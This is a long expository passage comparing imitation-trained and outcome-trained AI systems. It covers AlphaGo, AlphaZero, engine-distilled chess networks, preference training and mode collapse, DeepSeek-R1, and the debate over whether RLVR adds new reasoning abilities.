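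Gao and colleagues tried many ways to make the models more human. Telling a model to think step by step usually didn't help, and neither did giving it the age, income and other details of real people. When given a few sample answers, the models copied them. Switching from English to Chinese made GPT-4 reason less deeply and changed GPT-3.5's choices. The rules of the game were the same in every language, so a model that had learned how people play shouldn't have changed much.

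These were chat models, so the results don't show how a base model would play. The game also seems to be rare in the training text, so even a good imitator would have had little to copy. Only one model ever recited the game's instructions when asked, and it did so in 2.9 per cent of attempts.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

A better-known game tests the same kind of reasoning. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If they all work that out, the best guess is 22, and after another step it is 15. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, since at any higher average somebody would do better by guessing lower. Most people stop after a step or two, so in a typical group of beginners the average is in the thirties and the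 winning number is in the twenties.

Language models do well at this game by the usual measure, depth of reasoning. Gao and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 in which models reasoned at least as deeply as people. They also found that models could recite the game's rules in 75 to 100 per cent of attempts, while the same models could hardly ever recite the rules of the 11–20 game. The models may therefore be repeating what they have read about the game.

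In the game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, language models may be imitating the wrong people. The people who write about the game are mostly economists and teachers explaining why the answer is 0, and few ordinary players write down their guesses. A model that has learned from these explanations can look more rational than the average player and still lose. If the average guess is 36, the target is 24, and a guess of 33 is much closer to it than a guess of 0.

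All of these results are from 2024 or earlier. A reasoning model can work out both equilibria from the rules, so its choices may be less like people's unless the task is to predict what other players will do.

### A model trained on people's choices

In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to close the gap between models and people directly. They further trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a large collection of choices people made in psychology experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicts such choices better than the original Llama does.

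That improvement gives some idea of how closely an ordinary language model resembles people. The entropy of the choices adds the same amount to both models' losses, so any difference comes from how far each model diverges from people:

loss of Llama − loss of Centaur = divergence of Llama − divergence of Centaur

Centaur's divergence can't be below zero, so Llama's must be at least as large as Centaur's improvement over Llama. Training on general text therefore hadn't made Llama match the people in these experiments.

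Some of the gap may have little to do with psychology. Llama had to learn how the experiments are written up and what form the answers take, which would improve any model's predictions. The volunteers also differ from the people who wrote Llama's training text, so a perfect imitator of that text could still predict them badly.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step toward a single theory of the human mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions what Centaur's accuracy can show about how people think. The objection is reasonable, because a model can predict a choice correctly without reaching it the way a person does.

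The 11–20 game is a simpler test of whether Centaur behaves like people in a new situation. When Gao and colleagues had Centaur play it, its choices varied, as people's do, but their distribution still didn't match the human one. The only model that matched was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on the published choices and reasons of Arad and Rubinstein's players. Gao and colleagues think it just reproduced those data, and they don't expect it to behave like people in a game it hasn't seen.

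## How systems trained to win differ

A chess program can learn from whether it won instead of from what people played. An imitator is trained to predict recorded moves. An objective-driven system is trained to achieve a stated goal, such as winning, or searches during play for moves that serve that goal.

The trap position from the running example shows the difference, because there the most common move is the blunder. Assume, as before, that White wins 60 per cent of games after the sound move, 10 per cent after the blunder and 30 per cent after anything else, and loses the rest. Let V(y) be the chance of winning after move y. Training an imitator raises

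Σ p(y) log q(y)

which is highest when the model's probabilities q equal the players' shares p. Training a program to win raises

Σ q(y) V(y)

The second formula is highest when q puts all its probability on the sound move, however few people play it, because the formula doesn't include the players' shares. The sound move wins 60 per cent of games from this position, while a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 wins 28.7 per cent.

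The program has to estimate V from games. The correct values also change with the players' skill, since a sound move wins more often for someone who can follow it up.

### Learning from results and searching during play

A program can aim at winning by learning from results before the game starts, or by searching during the game, trying out moves and replies before it chooses. These methods are easy to confuse, but a program can use either one without the other.

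| | No search during play | Search during play |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from human moves | Maia | Allie's searching version |
| Learned from the results of its own games | AlphaZero's network alone | AlphaZero |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun uses "objective-driven" more narrowly, for systems that plan as they run to minimise a stated objective function. Stockfish fits his definition because it searches, but a network that learned from millions of wins and picks each move in a single pass does not. The broader definition covers both, so we need to ask how much of each program's strength comes from training and how much from search.

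### AlphaGo before and after self-play

In the board game Go, two players place stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so no program can search every continuation.

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate human players. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network predicted the human player's move 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier system.

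They then made a copy of the network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. Each game produced a single number z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training rules for the two stages are nearly the same:

| Stage | Training adjusts the network to raise |
|---|---|
| Imitation | log p(the human's move) |
| Self-play | z × log p(the network's own move) |

In the first stage, a move becomes more likely because a person played it. In the second, all the network's moves in a game become more likely if it won and less likely if it lost. A good move in a lost game therefore becomes less likely, but over many games good moves appear more often in wins. The blunder in the trap position loses nine times out of ten, so most adjustments make it less likely, however popular it was at the start.

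After self-play, the network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original imitator, a lead of about 240 rating points. It had started as a copy of the imitator, and neither network used search, so the improvement came from training on the results of games.

Some of that improvement may come from concentrating probability on fewer moves rather than from better judgement. Silver and colleagues suggest that people spread their choices over several promising moves, while training on results favours the single best one. Lowering the temperature also concentrates probability, but uses no information about who won. A match against an imitator that always plays its most likely move would show how much of the lead remains.

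The finished AlphaGo still used the imitator to suggest which moves to examine during its search. The imitator did this better than the stronger network, presumably because its suggestions were more varied.

AlphaGo also needed a value network to estimate who would win from a given position. Human games were poor training material for it because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues replaced the human games with 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the error became 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

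With both networks and the search, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

### AlphaGo Zero learns without human games

The next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how it started with random parameters and played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. For comparison, they also trained a network of the same design on human games.

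The human-trained network predicted 54.3 per cent of professional players' moves correctly, against 49.0 per cent for AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within the first 24 hours of training, so agreement with professionals was a misleading measure of strength. AlphaGo Zero was also better at predicting who won professional games, according to the paper's table of errors, although a sentence in the manuscript says the opposite.

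Strong play still overlaps a good deal with human play. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, predicted 51.3 per cent of professionals' moves without having seen a human game. The program also discovered several standard human corner sequences, though it later preferred new variations. If a system plays the same good moves as people, that is therefore weak evidence that it copied them.

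Silver and colleagues rated the larger version against its predecessors:

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui 5–0 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating falls by 2,130 points to 3,055, so most of its lead over the earlier programs depends on search during play. Even the lower rating doesn't measure how well a network can play after learning from game results alone, because this network also learned from the moves selected by search during training.

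AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it lost a 100-game match to AlphaGo Zero, 89 to 11. This suggests that starting from human games gave no lasting advantage. But the match doesn't isolate the effect of those games, because Master also used hand-designed features that AlphaGo Zero didn't have.

### AlphaZero's training loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Their program, AlphaZero, starts with the rules and a network with random parameters, then repeats five steps.

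1. The network takes a position and gives a probability P(a) for each move a. It also gives a value v, its estimate of the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win).
2. The program searches by playing out many short lines from the current position. At each point it follows the move with the highest score, explained below. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.
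3. The program plays a move at random in proportion to how often the search tried each one. Both sides play this way until the game ends and the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that v is closer to z and P is closer to π, the search's share of tries for each move.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

In the version published for AlphaGo Zero, the score in step 2 is

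Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value found after move a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is a constant. The second term makes the search start with moves to which the network gives a high probability. The term for a move shrinks each time the search tries that move, so the choice gradually depends more on the average value.

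Suppose the network starts in the trap position with the human mixture of 32 per cent for the sound move, 54.5 per cent for the popular blunder and 13.5 per cent for the rest. The average results after these moves are 0.2, −0.8 and −0.4, on the scale from −1 to +1. If each try returns the average for its move and c is 1, a search of 100 tries makes about 93 on the sound move, 5 on the blunder and 2 on the rest.

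Those shares then become the network's target. Leaving out a small penalty on large parameters, the quantity that training reduces in step 4 is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a)

The second part is the cross-entropy loss used to train an ordinary imitator, with the search's choices in place of people's. AlphaZero's network is therefore also an imitator, but it imitates the search, which is usually a stronger player than the network alone. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network a better player to imitate.

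The example assumes that the search already has accurate values, which a new network can't supply. At first, only finished games have reliable values, because the rules determine their results. The first part of the formula, (z − v)², trains the network to predict those results. Without it, the network's estimates could match the search's values even when both were wrong.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It scored 64 per cent of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing better lines to examine.

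Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that the match used a year-old version of Stockfish with too little memory, and that the fixed time of one minute per move kept it from managing its own time. DeepMind later published a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to those of engine tournaments. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, which cuts its lead to about 50 Elo points.

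### Imitating an engine instead of people

If an imitator's level depends on whom it imitates, a network that copies an engine should play far better than one that copies Lichess players. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far such copying can go in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took the positions from 10 million Lichess games, but instead of using the moves people had played, they had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, with 50 milliseconds for each. They then trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates.

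During a game, the network estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without looking further ahead. The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. Against other programs its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for Stockfish with the settings used for the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap of almost 600 points. People tend to resign lost games, while programs play on, and the network sometimes moved aimlessly in winning positions instead of finishing the game. Programs may also exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively, and the ratings of human and program opponents may not be comparable. The network also had a little help from Stockfish, which chose among the network's five best moves when both evaluated all five as almost certain to win.

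A separate tournament compared this network with programs that had learned from self-play. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method.

| Player | Learned from | Search during play | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's move probabilities | self-play | no | 1777 |
| AlphaZero | self-play | yes | 2470 |
| Leela's move probabilities | self-play | no | 2292 |
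| Leela | self-play | yes | 2858 |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | Stockfish's values | no | 2299 |

Search adds about 700 points to AlphaZero and almost 570 to Leela. Without search, a network that learned from winning isn't necessarily better than one that learned from an engine. But AlphaZero's network had only about a tenth as many parameters as the largest engine-trained network, so this doesn't show that engine values are the better training material. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading much into comparisons between programs that differ in so many ways.

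The cleaner experiment used one small network design and changed only what the network learned to predict. The ratings are relative to the network that copied Stockfish's chosen move.

| What the network predicts | Same number of games | Same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each legal move | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's chosen move | 0 | 0 |

With the same number of games, predicting the value of each move does best, largely because every position supplies around 30 examples instead of one. With the same number of examples, the two kinds of value prediction are about equal, and copying the chosen move is still about 250 points behind, probably because a chosen move contains less information. In the trap position, the copying network would learn that Stockfish prefers the sound move, but not how bad the blunder is. Ruoss and colleagues suspect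 that copying Stockfish's whole distribution over moves would close most of the gap.

All three networks learned from Stockfish's analysis rather than from their own wins. Ruoss and colleagues think this method is unlikely to produce a network much stronger than the engine that supplies the data, and even their largest network was still much weaker than Stockfish.

In the experiment, the network that copied chosen moves picked a legal one in 99.5 per cent of ordinary test positions. The network that predicted move values did so in only 0.5 per cent, because it had never seen an illegal move and its estimates for such moves were meaningless. This did no harm in games, because another program supplied the list of legal moves. AlphaGo Zero was also given the legal moves. Such systems therefore never play illegal moves, as language models sometimes do, but their networks did not have to learn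 to avoid them.

### A language model that learned from Stockfish

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea with a general language model in *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*. They further trained the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA on positions written in FEN and paired with moves that Stockfish chose. They report a rating of 1788 for the resulting model, ChessLLM.

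That figure is hard to accept. It comes from 100 games against a Stockfish level rated 1570 to 1720. ChessLLM won 30, drew 1 and lost 69, which implies a rating of about 1500 by the Elo formula. Its matches against two weaker levels imply ratings of about 1510 and 1570.

ChessLLM could also try up to ten times to produce a legal move. With a single try, Zhang, Han and colleagues report only that more than 90 per cent of its moves were legal. At exactly 90 per cent, it would lose about 92 per cent of 40-move games, according to the forfeit formula from the section on illegal moves.

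A rating of 1500 is no higher than that of the small networks trained on games by Lichess players rated below 1000. Evidently, a strong teacher is not enough to produce a strong player. Even the smallest of the main networks trained by Ruoss and colleagues, with 9 million parameters, reached 2054 against other programs. It learned from a great many move values, covering every legal move, while ChessLLM was trained only on the chosen moves. ChessLLM's teacher may also have been weaker than it appears. One part of the ChessLLM paper describes searches at least 12 moves deep, but another gives a depth of 1 for the searches that produced the training data.

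An imitator is unlikely to play better than the teacher it copies, and it can play much worse. A model that imitates Stockfish can beat most people without having learned from a single win, but only because Stockfish already existed for it to copy.

### What training to win requires

AlphaZero could learn without a teacher partly because chess supplies a simulator, a program that knows which moves are legal and what position follows each of them. AlphaGo Zero's search used one to work out every position it considered. Chess also supplies a clear score, since the rules decide who has won and nobody has to judge how good the play was.

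The third is a huge number of trials. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, which would take a person almost 8,000 years at ten games a day. Each game gives only one result for all its moves, so the program needs many games to find out which moves were responsible.

Most writing had no simulator, no quick and reliable score, and no way to make millions of attempts. For a letter asking a landlord to repair a boiler, a simulator would have to predict how that landlord would react to each possible wording. The repair could serve as a score, but it may take weeks, and it depends on the landlord's bank balance as much as on the letter. The tenant also can't send a million versions to see which works best. An essay on the causes of a war doesn't even have a score, because competent readers disagree about which essays are right.

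Readers' approval can only be a substitute for the real goal. In chess the score is the goal, so a program that gets better at raising its score always gets better at chess.

Starting from nothing is also harder in language than in chess. When two players choose legal chess moves at random, White wins about one game in ten, so AlphaZero's first games contained some information about winning. Random characters almost never form a correct argument, so a model that started by producing them would have almost no successes to learn from. Imitating people gives a language model a starting point, as it did for AlphaGo.

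Imitation also teaches one model many tasks at once. AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. A model trained on human text learns something about chess, law and boiler repairs from the same formula.

Some kinds of reasoning are more like chess than others. A program can check the final answer to many mathematics problems or run tests on code, and a language model can attempt the same problem thousands of times. After the model has learned to imitate people, developers can reward it for correct results on these tasks.

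## What changes when a language model is trained on outcomes

After next-token prediction, developers can train a language model further on people's preferences or on outcomes. In preference training, people compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they like. In outcome training, a program checks whether each answer is correct, which is possible for many problems in mathematics and programming. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes a simple version in which a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Researchers often call outcome training RLVR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

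A wrong answer that sounds convincing can get a high reward in preference training, because the raters may miss the mistake, but it gets no reward in outcome training. Apart from the source of the reward, the two methods work in much the same way, and the same formula describes how far each can move a model from its starting point.

### How far a reward can move a model

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before this training, π(y) the probability afterwards, and r(y) the reward. A model trained only to raise its average reward may drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, and train the new model to raise

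Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence from the new model to the old one, and β sets how heavily it counts. If Z stands for Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), the whole expression equals

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) Z / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

Z doesn't depend on π, and the remaining sum is another KL divergence, so it can't be negative. The expression is highest when that sum is zero, which happens when

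π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

In words, training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the trap position, a perfect imitator plays the sound move 32 per cent of the time. If a developer gives a reward of 1 for that move and 0 for any other, with β = 1, the sound move's weight rises from 0.32 to 0.32 × 2.72, or 0.87, while the other moves keep their combined weight of 0.68. Dividing by the new total of 1.55 gives the sound move a probability of about 56 per cent. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is 7.39 and the probability is about 78 per cent.

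The same reward does very little for a good move that the starting model almost never plays.

| β | Good move that starts at 32% | Good move that starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 69% |

What the model learned by imitation still matters if a developer chooses a small β, or drops the penalty altogether, as many researchers do. The formula gives the result of training that has tried every answer, but in practice a program can reward only the answers that the model produces. A move with a probability of 0.01 per cent has about a 0.16 per cent chance of appearing in 16 attempts, so training will usually never reward it. AlphaZero's search could try moves to which its network gave a low probability, whereas a language model in outcome training usually just samples.

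### Why raters push a model toward the typical answer

Preference training also favors text that sounds familiar, because people tend to like it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measured this preference using answers that raters had scored separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness score, and calculated each answer's probability under two large base models. The more probable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness score.

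*Verbalized Sampling* describes the raters' reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

where r_true is how good the answer really is and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, both clearly above zero. Putting this reward into the formula from the last section gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

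When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and the rest of the expression is the temperature formula with T = 1/γ. If α = β, then γ = 2, and sampling at temperature 1 is like sampling from the base model at temperature 0.5.

In creative writing, this makes the model repeat itself. In an example from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, five separate requests for a joke about coffee produce the same joke about a coffee that got mugged. In chess, it could also make the model play worse. If the raters can't tell which move in the trap position is better and α equals β, the probability of the blunder rises from 54.5 to 71 per cent, because it is the familiar move. Even when raters recognise the sound move, their preference for familiar moves can hold it back. With a true reward of 1 for the sound move and both α and β set to 1, the sound move reaches only 47 per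 cent, compared with 56 per cent if a program checked the moves.

Two equally correct answers can differ in other ways, which weakens the evidence. A typical answer may also be clearer or better organised, so some of the measured α may reflect a reasonable preference for good writing.

Some of the original variety remains after training. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for several answers, each with a probability, diversity in creative writing rose to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level, with no loss of factual accuracy.

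Models from different companies also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. It measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Within a single model, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the results compared time to a river.

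Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarity scores need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. Nobody had collected human answers to the same requests either, so the scores can't show that models are less varied than people. But Schaeffer and colleagues did find the river in 80.5 per cent of the metaphors about time in a new test with 15 models.

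It is also unclear how much of the narrowing comes from raters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some models lose most of their variety when trained on sample answers and others when trained on preferences. Some models are more varied than the data they should match.

Narrowing is clearest on a task where every option should be equally likely. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls, according to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026). At temperature 1, a base model approximates a random draw from the people in its data, while a chat model can be much closer to their most common choice.

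### DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case of outcome training in a large model comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with DeepSeek-V3 Base and gave it no human examples of reasoning. They asked it to write out its reasoning and then an answer. They rewarded it for a correct final answer and a correctly formatted response, but didn't require it to reason in any particular way.

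The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones are 0.25 below. Training makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

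The first result was the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, its accuracy rose during training from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking a majority vote over its answers raised this to 86.7 per cent. Both of these later scores are well above the average human competitor's. During training, its responses grew much longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches. At one stage the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in its reasoning.

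R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The reward for a correct answer did nothing to prevent this. To make the next model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues went back to human-style text. They first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, followed by outcome training, more examples and finally preference training.

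| Test | R1-Zero | After the conversational examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese national olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of user preference | 24.7% | 50.1% | 87.6% |

A model trained only on the examples was easier to use than R1-Zero but much worse at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker mathematics to the small number of examples. Further outcome training restored the AIME score, while most of the gain on AlpacaEval came in the last stage, which included preference training.

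DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, was built from the same base model as R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that it scored 39.2 per cent on the AIME, about half of R1's score. The base model's training on human text therefore doesn't fully determine how well models built from it will do at mathematics.

Guo and colleagues argue that copying human reasoning limits a model to the quality of the examples, and that outcome training lets it find better methods. They also conclude that base models have considerable potential for complex reasoning. If so, outcome training might mostly bring out solutions the base model could already produce.

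### New abilities or better odds?

To test this, researchers let the base model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of solving a problem is s on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − s)^k

A model can improve on the first attempt and still solve fewer problems overall, as in this invented example with two problems:

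| Model | Problem A, each attempt | Problem B, each attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before outcome training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After outcome training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and picture problems, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The models trained on outcomes did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. For the programming and picture problems, the starting models already had some post-training. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. On another test, the base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could.

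The base models may have reached some of their correct answers by luck, despite bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the working for problems that the models rarely got right. Of 25 such problems that the base model had solved on a test of school mathematics, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

Lost variety explains only part of the result. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, the trained model improved slightly but still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. They conclude that outcome training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones.

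A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. Unlike rewarding correct answers, imitation extended what the model could solve in this experiment, because the reasoning it copied came from a stronger model.

*ProRL* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, challenges the conclusion that outcome training can't add solutions. Nvidia's researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed to solve in every attempt. This suggests that earlier experiments may have been too short or too narrow for new abilities to appear.

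*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) partly explains how both sides could be right. It tracks individual problems during training, not just the total solved. The model began to solve some problems that it had failed in 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others. As training continued, the losses increasingly cancelled the gains. When the training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. The model may still be able to solve such problems, since with a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt it would fail eight times in a row about 85 per cent of the time.

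According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses may occur because training settles on a common wrong approach before the model has produced the rare correct one. They should mostly affect problems that the base model rarely solves. Problems it never solves can't get any worse.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can gain new abilities by becoming more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps to solve. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes all 50 about once in 70,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, the model solves the problem about 8 per cent of the time and will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts.

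*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also holds that outcome training can take a model beyond its base. Bangera and Gupta (2026) argue the opposite in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*. They followed a model with one billion parameters through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent on the first attempt and from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent within 256 attempts. They interpret this as the model getting better at using what it already knew. That is plausible, but the model could already solve nearly every problem before training, so the test left little room for new abilities to show. The rise within 256 attempts also differs from the result of Yue and colleagues, whose experiments showed a fall.

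The evidence suggests that outcome training mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, though it can also let the model solve some problems it couldn't solve before. Most of these experiments used small models, so how often this happens in the largest ones is unknown. Someone who can't check the answers benefits mainly from better first attempts, because a correct solution mixed in with 255 wrong ones is little help to them.

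### Rewarding a language model for good chess moves

Chess looks well suited to outcome training because an engine can score every move. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, tried it on two Qwen models and a Llama model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models the board and the legal moves for 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles.

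The experiments compared two kinds of reward. The sparse reward was 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for any other move. The dense reward was the chance of winning after the move, as estimated by the large engine-trained network of Ruoss and colleagues. In the trap position, the dense reward would be 0.6 for the sound move, 0.1 for the blunder and 0.3 for the other moves. If none of the model's attempts finds the sound move, every sparse reward is 0 and the model learns nothing. The dense reward still makes the other moves more likely than the blunder.

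The dense reward generally worked better than the sparse one, which failed completely for two of the three models, and it also beat direct training on the correct moves. But every model stopped improving once it solved about 25 to 30 per cent of the puzzles. Hwang and colleagues put human experts at 60 to 80 per cent, and the network that supplied the reward solved 95.4 per cent, so the quality of the reward wasn't the obstacle.

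Better examples of reasoning didn't help either. Hwang and colleagues first trained two of the models on 1,000 samples of o3's chess reasoning and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The models wrote more thorough analysis but stopped improving at a similar level, and the Llama model got worse.

The most likely cause is that the models knew too little chess to begin with. When Hwang and colleagues gave the original models a position and one to five moves, none of them ever wrote down the resulting position correctly. The test was strict, since one wrong character in the FEN string counted as a failure. But the models also did badly on the easier task of choosing the better of two moves, where the best score was 53.7 per cent, barely above chance. If a model can't work out the position after a move, it can't usefully look ahead, however well a program scores its final choice.

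Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, therefore taught a model more chess before rewarding it. They took a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on the best moves according to an engine, then on the best lines of play, each four to six half-moves long with a final evaluation. They mixed in smaller amounts of other chess material. Only then did they use reinforcement learning, again with an engine as the judge. (*ChessArena* (2025) describes a similar order for two models with 8 billion parameters: chess discussions, then data from games, then rewards based on Stockfish's analysis.)

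The resulting model did better than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI, on several chess tests. Reinforcement learning improved its moves and reduced the number of false statements it made about the board. Measurements taken before reinforcement learning predicted how good the model would be afterwards, as one would expect if a reward mainly builds on what the model can already do. The comparison with gpt-oss-120b favors the smaller model, though, because the tests used the same kinds of task as its training. The tests also used single positions, so they don't measure how well it would play a whole game.

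The type of chess data also affected the reasoning. A model trained on single best moves went on to play well, but its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. Models trained on whole lines of play reached a similar level, and their reasoning matched their moves. Good moves therefore don't show that a model found them through its written reasoning.

An engine or an engine-trained network judged the moves of all these models, so they were rewarded for moves that a stronger player rated highly rather than for winning games. This resembles training on Stockfish's evaluations more than AlphaZero's training on its own games.

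### Does human data set a limit?

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton think that AI systems need to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have nearly used up the best human data, and that this data can't include theorems and inventions nobody has come up with yet. They also think preference training is limited because raters judge a plan before anyone has tried it, so a model gets no reward for a good plan that raters underestimate.

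One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by people, much as AlphaGo started with human games, then generated about 100 million more and learned from whether the checker accepted them. Sutton's own position is stricter. When he told Patel that a language model has no goal, he was objecting to imitation as a foundation, and adding rewards later doesn't fully answer that objection.

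Yann LeCun doubts language models for different reasons. He argues that if each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course and the model can't recover, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n, the same formula that applies to a 50-step solution. He also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a system should plan its actions with a model of their consequences. Outcome training weakens the argument about errors because it can lower e and because models such as R1-Zero learn to go back and correct mistakes. It does much less to address his argument about the physical world.

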